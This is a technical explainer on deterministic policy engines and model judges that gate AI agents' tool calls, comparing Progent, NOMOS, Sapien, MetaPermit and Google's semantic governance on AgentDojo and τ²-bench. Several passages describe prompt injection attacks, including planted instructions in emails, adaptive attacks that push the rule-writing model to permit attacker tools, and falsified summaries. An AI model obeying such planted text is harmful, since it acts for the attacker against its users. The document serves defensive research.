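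Disselkoen and colleagues use differential random testing, in which a program generates random policies, data and requests, gives them to both the Lean model and the Rust version, and compares the answers. Each test target runs for six hours every day, long enough to test millions of inputs for most targets. The Lean model is fast enough for this, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

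Generating useful inputs was the difficult part. If the generator creates a policy and a request independently, the policy will usually refer to things that don't exist, and the test will exercise only error-handling code. The generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that refer to this data. A second generator deliberately produces conditions with type errors.

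Although the tests reached every line of the code, 35.5% of the conditions from the first generator were just "true" or "false". AWS added a generator for more varied expressions, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

Of the 21 bugs that random testing found, ten were disagreements between the Rust code and the Lean model, eight were in the parser and the formatter, and three were rules that the validator accepted but that caused type errors. The model wasn't always right, and in one case it rejected a valid IPv6 address. In another case, the code and the model measured the length of a text differently, because "length" can mean bytes, code points or visible characters, and AWS dropped the length feature before release.

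Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Some, including the validator bug that the termination proof had exposed, needed inputs too unlikely to come up at random. Others were in functions that no test called, or appeared only with malformed policies, which the generators never produced.

A team with a small JSON engine can use the same method without Lean. The second version can be a slow, simple program that tests every rule and denies the call if any rule denies it. Random tests can also check that, under "first deny wins", shuffling the rules never changes the decision and adding a deny rule never turns a denial into an approval. Microsoft's draft covers five programming languages, so its implementations could be tested against each other.

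### Auditing another team's engine

An auditor usually receives a design document and a demonstration, but neither shows how the engine handles an unusual call. The auditor can answer the questions below by observation.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does every tool call go through the engine? | A list of all code that can run a tool, and a forbidden call sent through the whole program without the tool running |
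| What happens to a call that no rule covers? | The decision for an invented tool name |
| Which tools have no rule? | The host's list of tools beside the rules that apply to each |
| Does each rule do what its owner wanted? | The owner's original sentence and the rule's table of tests, with near misses |
| Can an allow rule undo a denial? | The decision when two such rules apply to the same call, in both orders and with different priorities |
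| What happens when a fact is missing? | The decision with the database switched off |
| Can the model supply a fact that a rule trusts? | The host code that fills in each value under `context` |
| Would the tests notice a weaker rule? | A list of surviving mutants, with a reason for each |
| What did the last policy change permit? | The changed decisions from a replay, or a solver's comparison, and the name of the person who approved them |
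| Who can edit the rules or switch off the checks? | File permissions, the change history and a record of every period with the checks off |
| Is the reviewed policy the one in use? | The hash of the loaded file beside the hash of the reviewed one |
| Can someone recheck an old decision? | A decision that the auditor picks from the log and the team recalculates |

The auditor should choose the examples, since a team will naturally demonstrate calls it has already tested. It also helps to compare the tests with the project's original requirements. When rconcepcion added Firefox's engine, the acceptance criteria required it to fail closed for tainted or unknown contexts and fail open for clean ones. They also required tests of this behavior, but none of the 27 tests sets a taint value.

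The most important check is to send a forbidden call through the whole program and confirm that it is blocked. In the spring 2026 source, Firefox's dispatch code ran tools without calling the policy engine. None of the 27 tests could have detected this, because each one calls `evaluate()` or reads the policy file directly.

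## What experiments show about rule-based checks

An audit examines one engine. To find out how much such engines help in general, researchers compare the same agents with and without a rule-based check. Most of these experiments use one of two benchmarks.

AgentDojo has 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. Testers plant an attacker's instructions in data the agent reads, such as an email or a bank transaction. They record how often the agent carries out those instructions (attack success) and how often it finishes the user's task (task success). In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy, and a program compares the final database with the correct one.

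### Fewer successful attacks

Progent uses a language model to write the rules for each task. It cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to the latest version of the paper by Shi and colleagues. GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the rules. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

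For these tests, Progent accepted every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, as a careless user might. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy fixed throughout the AgentDojo task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

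Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B. They compared Progent with their own system, NOMOS, whose fixed rules come from a written policy.

| Defense | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

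There are only 16 banking tasks, so the gap between Progent and NOMOS in the last column could be due to chance.

Sixteen attacks got past Progent, and twelve came from two tasks in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. Progent's rules come from the user's request, so they couldn't restrict the recipient, and the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS had a rule, taken from the written policy, that allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. In one of the two tasks, this rule also blocked the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

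Progent does better when people write its rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks in a rerun with manual policies and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent.

### More completed tasks

A check can help even when nobody is attacking. Some of the airline tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the database ended up wrong even though no tool reported an error.

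Reddy and colleagues' four gates check cancellations, baggage changes, passenger counts and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, succeeded in 42.0% of its attempts, up from 29.6%. A second, larger set of runs gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers haven't repeated that test.

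The gates were most useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. But blocking an action doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a permitted alternative. In another task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

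Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered task success. However, removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, far less than the total gain of 12.4, so its exact share of the gain is uncertain. Gates made no clear difference in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden calls.

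Yu and colleagues used the same benchmark to count policy violations. With NOMOS, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but its task success didn't fall.

NOMOS makes each decision in microseconds. By comparison, a check built by Yu and colleagues, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before every change, made the average run 74% longer.

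### When the engine works but the rule is wrong

An engine can apply a rule to every call even if the rule doesn't capture what its author meant. The baggage gate in the airline study was deterministic, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were correct calls that it should have allowed.

NOMOS has the opposite problem in the banking tasks. Across 288 attacks, it blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In eight of them, however, the agent followed the planted instruction by paying someone else already in the account's history, which the policy allows. The benchmark counts these as failed attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the user still lost the money.

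Many of these mistakes begin when a person or a language model turns a policy into rules. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. A stronger model also made such mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool didn't have.

Checking a rule's form can also miss a bad rule. During development, one NOMOS rule passed all the structural checks but refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. Yu and colleagues discovered the problem by replaying recorded calls.

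A result such as "0% attack success" applies to an engine tested with one set of rules against one set of attacks. A company that uses the same engine with its own rules can't assume it will get the same result.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Earlier defenses tried to detect injected text or train models to ignore it, and researchers reported attack success rates near zero for many of them. Later attacks designed against twelve of these defenses got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that rule-based checks could also fail against attacks designed for them. They objected that researchers had validated these checks only on static benchmarks, whose attacks were fixed before the defense existed.

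Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that "only" was too strong. Shi and colleagues had already tried three kinds of adaptive attack on Progent. In one, the planted text included an instruction for the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. Attack success rose only slightly, even though Progent approved every expansion of permissions.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorized, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But task success under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

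This evidence is encouraging but limited. The adaptive attack may have done worse because its milder wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so those tasks don't test the defense. Narisetty and colleagues also didn't try automatically optimized attacks or attacks that use only permitted tools. Independent tests of this kind still seemed rare in November 2026. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes one with an open-weight agent in its literature review, probably the test by Narisetty and colleagues.

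Static benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of two newer models on 20 combinations of banking tasks and attacks. Both models resisted the standard attack without any defense, so a strict list of permitted actions could add almost no protection. But the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which reduced the task success rate without attacks from 100% to 80%.

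Testers can avoid both problems by assuming that the attack on the model has already succeeded and testing only the rules. Google researchers did this with Sapien, an engine whose rules cover sequences of calls.

### Rules about a sequence of calls

A rule that checks only the current call can't express "do not send email after reading a confidential file", because a `send_email` call doesn't include a record of which files the agent has read.

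The host can supply that fact by setting a flag in the context, as Firefox does for private data and untrusted input. A requirement rule for `send_email` could then include this condition:

```json
{
  "type": "equals",
  "actual": "context.readConfidentialFile",
  "expected": false
}
```

This works well for a few fixed restrictions. But the host needs extra code for each past event that a rule depends on, and it has to set the flag no matter how the agent opens the file.

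Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, put the sequence into the policy itself, using notation borrowed from regular expressions. If an agent has separate tools for public and confidential files, the email restriction could look like this:

```text
(send_email + read_public)* . (read_public + read_confidential)*
```

Here `+` means "or", `*` means "any number of times" and `.` means "then". In the first stage, the agent can send email and read public files. Once it reads a confidential file, it enters the second stage, which doesn't allow `send_email`. The engine tracks every position in the pattern that the calls so far could have reached, much like a linear-time text matcher, and denies any call that fits none of them.

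A Sapien policy can also save the result of one call and use it to check a later one. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A rule written in advance couldn't include the sender or the amount, so the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount found there.

A language model writes each policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have changed. Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on outside text. For these, the policy leaves a gap, which the model fills after the agent has fetched the text. Anyone who can edit the text can therefore influence that part of the policy.

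To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent. They looked for any sequence of calls allowed by the policy that achieved the attacker's goal. The result doesn't depend on how an injection is worded, which partly addresses the objection to static benchmarks, although the attackers' goals still came from a fixed list. The table compares Sapien with a simple list of allowed tools that a model wrote for each task.

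| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by Sapien | Attacks blocked by a list of allowed tools |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 93–95% | 83–87% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 65% | 32% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools. Its attacks are harder to block because they use the same tools as the user's task, so a list of allowed tools has to let many of the attacks through. These percentages aren't comparable with the 1.0% attack success reported for Progent, because Progent's test also counted every attack the model resisted by itself.

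The policies had little effect on ordinary work. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On Toolathlon, task success stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

The main drawback is the time it takes to write a policy. Sapien's fixed checks take less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. A 43-second wait would be far too long for a quick question to a shop's support agent, so fixed rules that the shop writes once are more practical there.

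Some of the attacks that Sapien allowed got through because of careless policies. One policy misnamed a parameter and left the real one unrestricted, a mistake that a loader could catch by comparing the policy with the tool's schema. But more than four fifths of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent summarizes interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejected candidate's result to "strong hire". A fixed rule can ensure that the agent writes to the right file, but it can't check whether the summary is accurate.

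### Language models as judges

A language model can try to answer such questions. Google's semantic governance policies, available as a preview in November 2026, let a company write its rules in plain language. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a model then judges whether each proposed tool call matches what the user asked for and complies with the company's rules. The system blocks any call that fails either test.

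Help Net Security describes Google's example of a finance agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. A JSON rule can check the addresses, but it can't recognize the results in a freely worded email. The judge can also catch an action that no rule mentions. In the same example, a document contains a hidden instruction for the agent to delete some drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

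However, the judge may give different verdicts on the same call. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns of this and advises companies to review the verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them. The wording of a rule can matter too. Google Cloud's *Best practices* recommends firm phrases such as "You mustn't allow" and advises against "Try to avoid". Because the judge reads the conversation history, an attacker's text may reach both the judge and the agent.

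One of Google's sample rules forbids automated refunds above $75, a limit that is better left to ordinary code.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, limit the judge's role. Their model only answers five multiple-choice questions about a proposed call:

- Does the user want an action or just a conversation?
- Is the request clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
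- Do the arguments follow from the request?

A fixed "first match wins" list, which denies by default, turns the answers into a decision.

Ma and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. With the model Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 26.49% to zero, but task success under attack also fell, from 62% to 50%. Most of that loss came from AgentDyn, where useful instructions sometimes come from third parties. A check that trusts only the user's own words blocks much of the work in such tasks. In AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, for example, task success dropped from 69% to 19%.

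Another experiment compared MetaPermit with a judge that used the same model and information but simply answered "allow" or "deny". On a sample of the attacks, agents using Qwen3-235B completed 29% of their tasks with MetaPermit and 13% with the judge. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded in either case.

MetaPermit's decisions still varied between runs. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests 20 times each, using the model MiniMax-M2.7. MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for 42% of the requests, compared with 32% for the direct judge. The fixed rules always turn the same five answers into the same decision, but the model gave identical answers in all 20 runs for only 6% of the requests. Ma and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "architectural rather than semantic", meaning that the rules always apply but the answers they rely on may be wrong.

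### Combining fixed rules with a judge

The evidence best supports combining fixed rules that set the limits with a model judge that can only add denials. If an attacker fools the judge, the fixed rules still apply.

Sapien works this way. Its policies can include a narrow question for a model judge, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. A "no" blocks the call, but a "yes" can't permit anything the rest of the policy forbids. In the security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker got a "yes" from every such check, so Sapien blocked 93–95% of the AgentDojo attacks without help from the judge. Google Cloud likewise presents its judge as an addition to fixed access controls, which it still considers essential.

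Sapien's results don't show how much protection a judge adds, because the tests didn't count its contribution. The model's checks added between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, and some blocked legitimate work. One check rejected a change to a rent payment because the user had called it a "standing order" but the bank's data listed it as a one-time payment.

A shop could use fixed rules for refund amounts, account status and permitted tools, and use a judge only to check text, such as whether an email to one customer reveals another customer's details. Most calls would not need a judge, and a wrong verdict could delay an email but could not approve a $10,000 refund.
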